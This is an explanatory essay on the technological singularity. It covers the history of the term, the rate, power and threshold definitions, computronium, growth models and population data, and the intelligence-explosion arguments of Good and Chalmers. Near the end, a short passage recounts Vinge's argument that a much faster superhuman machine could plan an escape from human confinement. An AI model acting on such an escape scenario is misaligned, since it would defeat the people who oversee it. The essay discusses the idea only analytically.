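# The technological singularity as a threshold of human understanding, and whether it implies expanding computronium

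## Where the term comes from and what it has been used to mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history at which technology, especially artificial intelligence, transforms human life beyond recognition. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, and philosophers, economists and computer scientists have argued about it since, partly over what the term means. Some writers use it to mean a speed of progress, others the arrival of minds more intelligent than any human's, and others the point past which people can no longer predict or understand events. Many also expect the process to end with matter across space turned into computers, or "computronium".

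### Two borrowed images

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well-behaved. For example, 1/x grows without bound as x shrinks towards zero, and is undefined at zero. Similarly, a quantity that follows 1/(t₀ − t) over time grows without bound as the date t₀ approaches. An exponential curve, which doubles at regular intervals, has no such point because its value is finite at every date. *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical* raises this point about Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor whose books made the technological singularity famous and who reasons mainly from exponential trends.

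A function can also be singular without becoming infinite. The graph of the absolute value of x has a corner at zero, where the value is 0 but the slope jumps from −1 to 1. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who did most to establish the term, had this looser sense in mind. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that he took from mathematics the idea of a place where some regularity disappears, whether or not anything becomes infinite. He took from physics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know.

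The physical image behind the term is the black hole, which has two parts that writers on the singularity often confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) defines a spacetime singularity as a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in another basic physical structure, and adds that many see it as an edge of spacetime. At the centre of a black hole, general relativity predicts infinite density in zero volume. The event horizon, which Lumen Learning's astronomy text *Black Holes* treats separately, is a surface of finite size around the centre, and light from inside it cannot get out. Nothing need be infinite at the horizon. An astronaut falling through the horizon of a very large black hole would notice nothing special at the moment of crossing, but an outside observer would lose sight of the astronaut.

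Vinge's first printed version, in 1983, compared the coming transition to the tangled spacetime at a black hole's centre, where physical laws fail, although the horizon is what keeps an outsider from seeing in. Kurzweil based his metaphor on the horizon. Replying to a critic in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he wrote that the metaphor had never referred to infinity, and that seeing past the historical horizon is difficult but not impossible, since people can reason about the inside of a black hole without going there. By 2024, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, his stated reason for using the word was that it captures people's inability to comprehend so radical a shift with their present intelligence.

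If the singularity is defined by what people can predict, whether one occurs depends on who is predicting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point in *Re: Black Goo* (1997), a mailing-list reply to a correspondent who had defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. On that definition, Bostrom wrote, no singularity would occur for anyone who found a way to make a meaningful prediction, even if change accelerated immensely and computing power exploded. He proposed calling the correspondent's concept "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the upheaval itself. Because the definition depends on the observer, some people can also argue, as the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* reports, that a singularity of some sort has already happened, since earlier cultures could not have foreseen today's networked world.

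### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The worry that machines will outthink people is older than the term "singularity". Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, finds it in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. The term came from an obituary of John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the acceleration of technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

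This is Ulam's summary of a conversation with von Neumann, published after von Neumann's death, though later writers usually quote it as von Neumann's own statement. The summary does not make clear which of them chose the word "singularity". It comes at the end of a paragraph about a different worry, that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science.

The phrase would have sounded technical to two mathematicians. In the theory of complex functions, 1/z has a well-behaved kind of singularity at zero, where its magnitude grows without bound. At an *essential* singularity, such as that of e^(1/z) at zero, the function approaches no limit, finite or infinite, and it takes values arbitrarily close to any given number however near one gets to the point. On the following page Ulam writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", a technique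 for extending a function beyond the region where it is known. The technique cannot extend a function to a singular point. We don't know whether Ulam intended the connection. If he did, his image was one of forecasting that fails, and had little to do with a quantity that becomes infinite.

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which machines cleverer than people design machines cleverer still. Good's argument later became central to the subject, but Vinge connected it to the word "singularity". In a 2001 interview quoted under *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge dated his first use of "technological singularity" to a panel in 1982. He then published a piece of about 900 words in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his first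 attempt at the idea in print. In it he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass far beyond human understanding.

Vinge gave a fuller statement at a NASA symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named four ways it might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He quoted Ulam's recollection and remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would get a glut of technical riches and never properly absorb them.

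Yet the same essay also describes the singularity as a runaway that might take the blink of an eye, and as a point where "our models must be discarded". In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, Vinge said he used the name because things are completely unknowable beyond that point. These descriptions fit together as long as a superhuman mind causes both the rapid change and the unknowability. If such a mind could arrive without one of those effects, the descriptions would no longer all refer to the same event.

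In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his best-known book, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so rapidly, and with such deep impact, that human life is irreversibly changed. Growth rates would remain finite but look vertical to an unenhanced human. Kurzweil claimed von Neumann as a forerunner too, but when he quoted Ulam's sentence he left out the words about changes in the way people live. He read the rest as an observation that progress is exponential, though the sentence mentions acceleration but not exponential growth. His singularity is less of a break for those who take part, because he expects people to merge with their technology and grow more intelligent as it does.

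### Nine meanings and three definitions

In a published exchange about Vinge's essay in 1998, Bostrom distinguished at least three claims in the idea of the singularity. He named them Verticality (technology develops extremely fast), Superintelligence (machines come to exceed human minds) and Unpredictability (beyond some point nobody can know what will happen). Vinge seemed to believe all three. If only the first two came true, one could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one but Vinge had mistaken its nature. Bostrom called the choice between these descriptions a purely verbal question, but thought it worth settling so that people would stop talking past one another. He was unsure that unpredictability would hold, and regretted that some people had made it part of the definition, because he thought it created a mental block.

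His three claims yield the three definitions that matter most in the later debate:

- On the **rate definition**, the singularity is technological or economic growth that becomes extremely fast.
- On the **power definition**, it is the arrival of minds much more capable than human ones. The usual name for such a mind is a superintelligence, meaning one that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task.
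- On the **threshold definition**, it is the point past which human beings cannot predict or understand what happens.

The threshold definition covers both failing to predict the future and failing to understand it, which are different. Sailors could predict the tides long before anyone understood them, and meteorologists understand the weather well but can't say whether it will rain on a given day two months from now. Similarly, people might understand a future once it came even if they could not forecast it, or forecast its outline and still not understand it at all.

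Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, later compiled a longer list. His paper *An overview of models of technological singularity* gives nine meanings from the literature. The last column of the table below, which is not from Sandberg, shows the definition each meaning comes closest to.

| Meaning | What happens | A proponent | Closest definition |
|---|---|---|---|
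| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil | Rate |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of better technology | Gary Flake | Rate |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good | Power, with rate |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Smarter-than-human intelligence comes into being | Singularity Institute | Power |
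| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict from present knowledge | Vernor Vinge | Threshold |
| Phase transition | New forms of organisation take over, for instance posthumans in place of humanity | Valentin Turchin | None |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis changes the dynamics | Didier Sornette | None |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve, and the singularity is where it begins to slow | Theodore Modis | Rate |
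| Infinite progress | Some rate of progress reaches infinity in finite time | Few if any; perhaps Frank Tipler | Rate |

Two of the nine, the phase transition and the complexity disaster, fit none of the three definitions. A phase transition could be slow, and those living through it could understand it fully. A complexity disaster is a crisis caused by growth, regardless of what minds exist at the time. The inflexion point fits poorly under "rate" because it marks when acceleration ends. Sandberg still reduces the list to three main groups much like those above, and credits Bostrom with noticing them first.

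Sandberg writes that some of the meanings may imply others, but that authors often conflate developments that probably, though not necessarily, happen together. He counts Vinge's 1993 essay among the texts that mix several senses. The name has also led people to suppose that a technological singularity requires a mathematical one, and to dismiss the whole idea as unphysical. Even writers who use the term in the same sense may disagree about whether the change begins in one small group or across the whole economy, whether it takes hours or generations, and whether the word refers to a single event or to the long process around it.

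Conflating the claims blurs the discussion and can also produce contradictions, because their strongest versions conflict. Yudkowsky (2007), an advocate of the intelligence explosion, distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity and wrote that their core claims support one another, while their strong claims tend to contradict each other. For example, in the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicts that the civilisation of 2099 will be capable of 10⁶⁰ calculations per second. This is a prediction about a time well after the singularity, so it is inconsistent with the claim that nothing beyond the singularity can be predicted. Kurzweil does not make that claim, which is why he says "difficult" where Vinge said "unknowable".

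Some authors have responded by giving up the word. In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of his 2014 book on superintelligence, Bostrom sets aside the "miscellaneous notions" that people gather under it. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, reports that AI alignment researchers now seldom use the term. The terms they use instead, such as "takeoff" and "intelligence explosion", largely refer to what the rate and power definitions describe. The threshold definition has no such replacement in common use.

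### Computronium

"Computronium" also has two senses, and the second grew out of the first. In 1991 Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a proposal for what they called programmable matter. Encyc's *Programmable matter* describes it as a mass of very small computing elements spread through space, each exchanging signals only with its nearest neighbours. Physical matter also acts locally, so such a substrate is well suited to simulating real materials. Between 1987 and 1993 the two men developed and built a machine, the CAM-8, which Toffoli (2021) lists in his curriculum vitae as an embodiment of the concept. The name computronium was in use for their work by August 1991.

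In the second sense, the one used in arguments about the singularity, computronium is matter arranged as the best possible computer for its quantity. This usage was current by November 1998, when a member of a mailing list asked Eugene Leitl whether he had invented the word for optimised computing matter. Leitl (1998) answered with a passage from Margolus, who expected the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future to be crystal-like arrays of identical elements, because such arrays would be easier to design, build and test. Margolus was making a point about engineering. The claim that some arrangement of matter is the best that physics allows goes much further, and nobody has built such an arrangement.

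The definition specifies how well the matter computes but not how much of it there is, so anything from a kilogram to a galaxy could qualify. Kurzweil puts the potential of a one-kilogram computer at 10⁴² calculations per second, ten thousand trillion times his estimate for all human brains together, and that of the whole universe at about 10⁹⁰. A civilisation that wants more computation can therefore grow inward, by making a fixed amount of matter compute more efficiently, or outward, by turning more matter into computers. Both could end in computronium, but only outward growth makes it expand.

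Kurzweil includes the expansion in his account from the first chapter. In the last of his six epochs of evolution, intelligence spreads out from the Earth and reorganises matter and energy to provide an optimal level of computation, which he calls the ultimate destiny of the singularity and of the universe. He is not consistent about how the singularity and the expansion are related. In one passage the singularity itself spreads through the universe, and in another the spreading happens in its aftermath. Expansion is part of the word's meaning in the first passage, but in the second it is a prediction that needs an argument. Fiction has made the picture familiar without supplying that argument. In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005), for example, the remade solar system becomes a single set of nested computing shells around the sun.

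Choosing a definition leaves two questions open. The first is whether human understanding has a limit of the kind that the threshold definition requires, or whether events would merely become harder to follow. The second is whether very fast growth, or very powerful minds, would lead to computronium that expands through space. The answers constrain each other. If nothing past the threshold could be predicted, nobody before it could know that matter would be turned into computers. A writer who is confident of the expansion therefore has to accept that some of what happens past the threshold can be predicted.

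## The singularity as a rate of growth

Defining the singularity by its rate of growth is attractive mainly because people can check it. The definition needs only a quantity, such as population or economic output, and a record of how quickly it grows. A writer who uses it doesn't have to define intelligence, say what a human mind could follow, or assume that the change comes from AI. Forecasts of this kind can be publicly proved wrong, as a famous one was on 13 November 2026.

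Growth sped up enormously when people took up farming and again when they industrialised, so another jump would have precedents. There is also a mechanism for one, since growth reinforces itself wherever a larger economy finds improvements faster and those improvements make it larger still. After reviewing the mathematical models, Sandberg concluded that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

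### The growth equation

Many of these models reduce to a single equation, or behave much like it:

X′ = gX^φ

X is whatever grows, X′ is how much it gains per year, and g is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent φ (the Greek letter phi) measures how strongly the existing stock of X helps to produce more. Dividing both sides by X gives the percentage growth rate, gX^(φ−1), and there are three cases:

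- If φ is below 1, the percentage rate falls as X rises. X keeps growing, but ever more slowly in percentage terms.
- If φ equals 1, the rate stays at g for ever, which is exponential growth.
- If φ is above 1, the rate rises with X, and X reaches infinity at a finite date. This is hyperbolic growth.

In the table below, X starts at 1 and g is 0.02, so all three versions begin by growing at 2% a year.

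| Year | φ = ½ | φ = 1 | φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 45 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 49 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.3 | 2.7 | infinite |

For φ = 2 the solution is X = 1/(1 − 0.02t), which becomes infinite in year 50, when the denominator reaches zero. X doubles only in year 25. If φ is only slightly above 1, X takes much longer to become infinite. With φ = 1.1 it takes 500 years, and in year 50 X is about 2.9, compared with 2.7 under ordinary exponential growth. Fifty years of imperfect economic data might not be enough to distinguish the two.

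The doublings in the last column take 25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25, and the infinite series adds up to 50 years. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, and later Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this arithmetic to machines. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers are programs running on the computers they improve. After the first doubling, they do the next two years' worth of work in one calendar year, the next in six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

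Solomonoff's formal model, which Sandberg describes, adds the effect of spending. More spending on machines increases the effective number of AI researchers, and more researchers make computing power per dollar double faster. Starting from a four-year doubling time, the equations reach infinity after about 4.5 years if spending is set at 1 in the model's units, 11 years at 0.1 and 21 years at 0.01, so a hundredfold cut in spending lengthens the time less than fivefold.

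The series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling took one and a half times as much work as the one before, the total would be eight years instead of four. If each took twice as much, the extra work would cancel the extra speed, and doublings would keep arriving every two years. If each took more than twice as much, doublings would come further and further apart. These three cases correspond to φ greater than 1, equal to 1 and less than 1. One piece of evidence for the slower cases is Rescher's law, also reported by Sandberg, which says that the number of first-rate scientific findings grows only with the logarithm of investment, so exponentially growing budgets produce only a steady stream of them.

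Growth theorists have often ruled out φ above 1 because it makes knowledge infinite in finite time. Sandberg quotes a paper that also rules out models in which knowledge was zero at a finite date in the past, which leaves only φ = 1. Sandberg objects that a model can describe a few centuries well without holding for all time. Physicists likewise treat the singularities in theories of gravity as signs of where the theory stops applying.

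### Population as a test case

Human population has the longest record of any quantity to which people have fitted the equation. The economist Michael Kremer gave a reason to expect φ = 2 for it. The model of Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, has three parts:

1. Output Y depends on technology A and the number of people L, with diminishing returns, so that Y is proportional to (AL)^(1−α), where α lies between 0 and 1.
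2. Population grows until output per person falls to subsistence. Better technology therefore leads to more people, not richer ones, and L is proportional to A^((1−α)/α).
3. An idea that one person uses remains available to everyone else. Twice as many people therefore improve everyone's technology twice as fast, so A′ = BLA for some constant B.

Together these give L′ = [B(1−α)/α]L², which is the growth equation with φ = 2.

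The model implies that population should grow at a percentage rate proportional to its size, and Kremer found that over most of history it did. He also found that among societies with no contact through which technology could spread, those that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth. The proportionality is only rough, however. In DeLong's (1998) figures, population rose from 170 million to 265 million between the years 1 and 1000, or about 0.04% a year, and from 720 million to 1.2 billion between 1750 and 1850, or about 0.5% a year. Population was about four times as large in the later period but grew more than eleven times as fast.

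Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois found nearly the same curve in 1960, without the economics. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), they reasoned that a denser population may solve its problems better because people can communicate and form coalitions. They fitted their curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives their formula as 179 billion divided by (2026.87 − year)^0.99, which amounts to φ = 2.01. The formula makes population infinite late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. They chose 13 November as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

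The formula predicted population well for a long time. According to the economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), it consistently beat conventional demographic projections, which were too low in the 1960s and 1970s. *Doomsday Friday* (Pielke, 2026) compares its later predictions with the actual population. The formula implied about 5.0 billion people in 1990, and the world had passed 5 billion by 1987. But it gave 26.6 billion for 2020 and more than 200 billion for the doomsday date in 2026, when the actual population is about 8.3 billion.

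Accounts differ on when world population stopped following the curve. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* puts the divergence in the late 1970s, and SciTechDaily puts it around 1993. Part of the explanation may be that the growth rate started falling long before the total fell behind the formula. According to Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, the rate peaked in 1963 at over 2% a year and had fallen below 1% by 2020. The formula implies a rate of only about 1.6% for 1963, but about 14% for 2020. Because population was growing faster than the formula implied in 1963, the total went on matching the formula for roughly three decades after the growth rate peaked.

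Kremer's model failed because the link it assumed between output and births broke down. Pielke notes that families chose to have fewer children as incomes, schooling and urbanisation rose. More people may still produce more ideas, but in richer societies better technology no longer led to more people. Even without this change, biology would have kept the population from following the curve to its final date. According to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), demographers pointed out that the population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes to make a baby. Under the formula, each doubling takes about half the time left before the final date, so the doubling time would have fallen below nine months in 2025.

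In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko refitted the curve with newer data. He plotted the inverse of the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line heading for zero. The data from 1700 to 2000 follow a line that would reach zero in 2030, but after 2000 they bend away from it. Before 1700, the data fit a much slower hyperbola that would reach infinity in 3130. Someone extrapolating in 1690 would therefore have predicted a date eleven centuries later than the one implied by the next three hundred years of data. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, which Kremer's equations leave out.

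Yakovenko forecasts that the world's population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. That figure already looks too low compared with United Nations data, although he fitted World Bank data, which run slightly lower. The United Nations (2024) expects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

A mathematical singularity in a model may still mark a real change. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette fitted both population and economic output and found a common critical date of 2052, give or take ten years. They took this to signal an abrupt transition to a new regime, and thought the world had already entered it because population growth had peaked around 1970. This is a reasonable reading of such curves, but it gives up most of what made the rate definition attractive, because the equation implies that something must change without specifying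 what. A fall in birth rates would count as much as an explosion of technology.

### Accelerating returns and growth modes

Kurzweil bases his forecast of very fast but finite growth on what he calls the "law of accelerating returns". It starts from the observation that people use the methods of one stage of technology to create the next. In the formal version that Sandberg sets out, the pace of technology is proportional to the stock of knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to that pace, so knowledge grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. Kurzweil then adds that as computing becomes more effective, people devote more resources to it, and he assumes that those resources also grow exponentially. The percentage growth rate then rises exponentially too, though the quantity that is growing remains finite at every date. For example, a quantity whose growth rate starts at 2%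 a year and doubles every decade would be growing at 64% a year after 50 years, and would be more than 7,000 times its original size.

Sandberg questions the assumption that resources grow independently of the knowledge they help to produce. If knowledge also increased resources, he argues, the equations would generally reach infinity at a finite date. Small differences in the feedback can change this result. The roboticist Hans Moravec explored variants in which X′ = (1 + log X)X gives very fast but finite growth, while squaring the logarithm gives a true singularity. Kurzweil preferred the finite version because he thought that a network's value to each user rises only with the logarithm of its size, and that infinite information was unlikely. Economic measurements are not precise enough to settle whether the logarithm should be squared, so the choice depends largely on which outcome a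 modeller finds believable.

Robin Hanson, an economist, found jumps in the record where others had found a smooth curve. As Sandberg summarises the work, Hanson could fit estimates of world output over two million years well with three exponential modes of growth:

| Mode | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

Within each mode, output grows at a roughly constant rate. Each transition took less time than output took to double in the old mode, and raised the growth rate about a hundredfold or more. A hyperbola fitted the same data worse than this sequence of modes. If another transition matched either of the previous two speed-ups, about 250-fold and 140-fold, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson thought a new mode might begin this century, assuming each mode lasts a similar number of doublings.

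This is probably the best historical argument for a singularity in the rate sense, because it doesn't require anything to become infinite and it rests on changes that have already happened. But it generalises from two transitions, and the data are thin. Nobody recorded world output for most of the period. Hanson (2000) used a series that DeLong had completed using a relation between population growth and income per person that seems valid for roughly 1850 to 1950. The underlying population estimates are largely the ones Kremer used, so the two studies are not independent. The 6.3-year doubling time for industry also describes the fitted curve, not measured growth. It implies growth of about 11% a year, around three times the world economy's recent rate.

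### How fast is fast enough?

An exponential curve doubles at regular intervals, so no point on it is special, and the "knee" where it seems to turn upwards depends on how the chart is drawn. Extending the time axis by a century moves the knee by a century. Anyone who believes growth is exponential and wants to date a singularity must therefore take the threshold from something other than the curve, such as the length of a human life or the time a legislature needs to pass a law. By the first standard, the singularity has already happened, because output once took dozens of generations to double and now doubles well within a lifetime. Sandberg notes that Hanson's model is unusual in implying several past singularities.

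The most natural outside standard is how fast people can adapt, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that they adapt very well. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that the takeoff had started and felt much less strange than one might expect. He argued that people get used to each new wonder and soon expect it as a minimum. He also wrote that exponential progress looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back, although it is one smooth curve.

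That fits exponential growth, which looks the same from every point, but it fits hyperbolic growth much less well. In the φ = 2 example, doublings take 25 years at the start but only six months by year 49, and any fixed speed of adaptation must eventually fall behind. If the threshold in the rate definition is set by people's ability to adapt, as Altman's argument implies, there would be no singularity as long as people kept pace, however fast the economy grew, and there could be one at a modest rate if they did not. Whether it occurs would depend on the people as much as on the growth, just as it depends on the observer under the threshold definition.

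The answer also depends on what one plots. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, collected turning points in evolution and history from various sources and fitted an S-shaped curve that puts the present about halfway along. Kurzweil re-plotted the same data and concluded that their rate is doubling every decade. Sandberg lists other attempts. One author derived 2053 from five "mindsteps" in human thought, others got about 2080 from the timing of economic crises, and a study of discoveries in physics placed the midpoint of that science in 1925, which would put its singularity a century ago. All of them had to decide what counts as an event, and recent events are easier to remember and can look more dramatic.

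Modis's S-curve is the logistic, which follows X′ = r(K − X)X, where K is the upper limit on X. The curve is almost exponential while X is small and flattens as X nears K. The inflexion point, which Modis identifies with the singularity, comes halfway up, where X grows fastest. Critics of the singularity often argue that every apparently exponential trend becomes an S-curve once it meets physical limits. They are surely right about any growth that consumes matter or energy, since the speed of light limits how much of either a civilisation can reach. Knowledge is a less clear case, because nobody knows whether there is a limit to what is worth finding out.

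The early part of a logistic curve contains little information about K. When X has reached a tenth of its limit, the percentage growth rate is still nine tenths of its initial value. The data would therefore look much the same whether the limit was close or too far off to matter for centuries. New technologies can also replace old ones before they flatten. Sandberg describes research by Meyer and Vallee, who found that measures such as power and speed had grown faster than exponentially overall, through a succession of smaller logistic curves. In a related model of cities, innovation rises more than in proportion to population, but a city needs a new round of innovation to escape collapse when resources run short, and each round has to come sooner than the last.

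### Growth in late 2026

Nothing like a singularity has yet appeared in economic output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's large-scale model to estimate how much the AI boom has changed the US economy. Spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, which is more than the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, but he finds that the buildout has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Spending is 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three quarters of that goes on imports, which don't count towards American output. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brings the effect to about 0.6%, which an economy growing at 2% a year gains in less than four months.

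These are effects on demand, since companies are buying more and shareholders are spending more, as they might in any investment boom. Furman finds that the effect would roughly reverse if the boom ended. The growth equation depends on whether AI makes the economy more productive, and especially on whether it makes further improvements easier to find. Furman's simulation leaves productivity out, and he calls the signs of a gain "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) agree that the effect on productivity is small so far. They think the recent rise in US productivity growth probably has causes older than generative AI, and they find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

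Even the size of the boom depends on how economists measure it. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) reports estimates of AI's direct share of US growth in 2025 that range from zero to 92%, largely because economists treat imported equipment differently. Some of the spending may also have displaced other spending. Furman notes that private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Growth that looks like the start of a singularity would therefore appear in data-centre spending but not in spending on everything else that companies build.

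Small effects today don't rule out large ones later, because a total can be a poor guide to how its growth rate will change, as the population record showed. In theory, growth could accelerate because machines could restore the link in Kremer's model that falling birth rates broke. If AI can do the work of researchers, an economy can again turn extra output into extra researchers, and much faster than before, because factories can produce machines on demand while children have to grow up. In a model of Hanson's that Sandberg describes, machines that can replace human workers raise the growth rate at least tenfold, so that the economy doubles in months. Hanson gets this result without assuming that technical progress speeds up. Adding self-improving machines would make the change faster still.

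The case against accelerating growth centres on bottlenecks. In a talk summarised in the Hoover Institution's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the growth economist Chad Jones asked whether growth will accelerate over the next two decades or whether bottlenecks will sharply limit it. If machines did 90% of the work in some process instantly, and people did the rest at today's pace, the process would run only ten times as fast, however good the machines became. For growth to keep accelerating, machines would have to take over the remaining 10% as well.

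## The singularity as the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence

Writers who define the singularity by power care less about how fast the world changes than about what kind of mind is changing it. Farming and industry sped up growth enormously, but both were the work of human minds, and the people who planted the first crops had much the same brains as the people who built the first computers. On the power definition, the singularity is the arrival of a machine that thinks better than any person, whatever growth rate follows.

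Unlike counting doublings, defining the singularity as the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence does not require anyone to pick a point on a smooth curve or decide how fast is too fast for people to adapt. A machine more intelligent than humans could also change who makes the decisions, which fast growth alone would not necessarily do. Vinge wrote that people could no more use such a machine as a tool than rabbits or chimpanzees can use people as theirs.

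Vinge called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" and treated speed as its consequence. His best analogy came from evolution. In natural selection, animals live or die with each change, so the world acts as its own simulator. People can try things out in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge expected superhuman minds to run such simulations much faster still, and so to differ from people as radically as people differ from other animals.

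Vinge also described a world without a singularity. Computers would become very powerful, but hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvements. Nothing would ever "wake up". Vinge thought people would probably see this as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

It is hard to decide what counts as greater than human. Vinge remarked in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. If people with tools count, superhuman intelligence already exists, and if organisations count, it has existed for even longer. The answer depends on whether one compares the machine with an unaided person, a person with tools or a whole research community, and the best-known argument for the intelligence explosion is vague about which comparison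 it uses.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good's 1965 argument takes only a few sentences, which Vinge quotes. It has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
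5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good added that such a machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

The first two steps imply that the machine would be a far better designer than any individual, but not that it could design something better than itself. Large teams design advanced machines, drawing on the work of many others, and a machine could be a better designer than every member of a team without being better than the team as a whole.

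The fourth step also requires that the improvements don't shrink too quickly, and Good gave no reason to think they wouldn't. Suppose each machine can build a better one, but the improvements shrink by half each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The series of machines would never end, yet their capability would level off at about 21% above that of the first rather than explode.

### Chalmers's version

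The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill these gaps in a 2010 paper, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. He distinguished three levels. AI is machine intelligence of human level, AI+ exceeds the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
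3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops machines or people from using abilities they have, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to proceed. Chalmers allowed "before long" to mean centuries and "soon" to mean decades.

For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. He also argued that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, designers with foresight should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on how people reach AI. If they use what he called an extendible method, one that yields more intelligent systems when people improve it, they can go past the human level by improving the method further. Having children produces human-level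 intelligence, but it is not extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children.

Good's argument was weakest at the third premise, which Chalmers supported with a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the successor can then improve on itself by at least 10% when it builds the next machine. Gains of 10% compound to a thousandfold increase after 73 generations. Chalmers also showed that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It requires only some ability that helps machines build machines with more of that ability, and that tends to rise along with the other abilities people care about.

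As evidence for the thesis, he observed that modest differences between people seem to make large differences to what they design. Alan Turing, for example, helped to invent the computer, while an average person invents nothing of importance. But this example compares two designers who face the same problem at the same time, and the thesis requires the better designer to do as well on the next problem, which may be harder.

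### Faster minds and better minds

A mind could exceed a human one simply by running faster. Vinge called this weak superhumanity, and used it to argue that people couldn't safely keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked his readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. In three weeks of the masters' time, the prisoner would have more than 57,000 years to plan an escape.

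Strong superhumanity would be more than a human-level mind running faster. Vinge could not describe it precisely, so he used a dog to illustrate the difference. He thought a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would not add up to a single human insight. He complained that many speculations about superintelligence assumed only the weak, sped-up kind.

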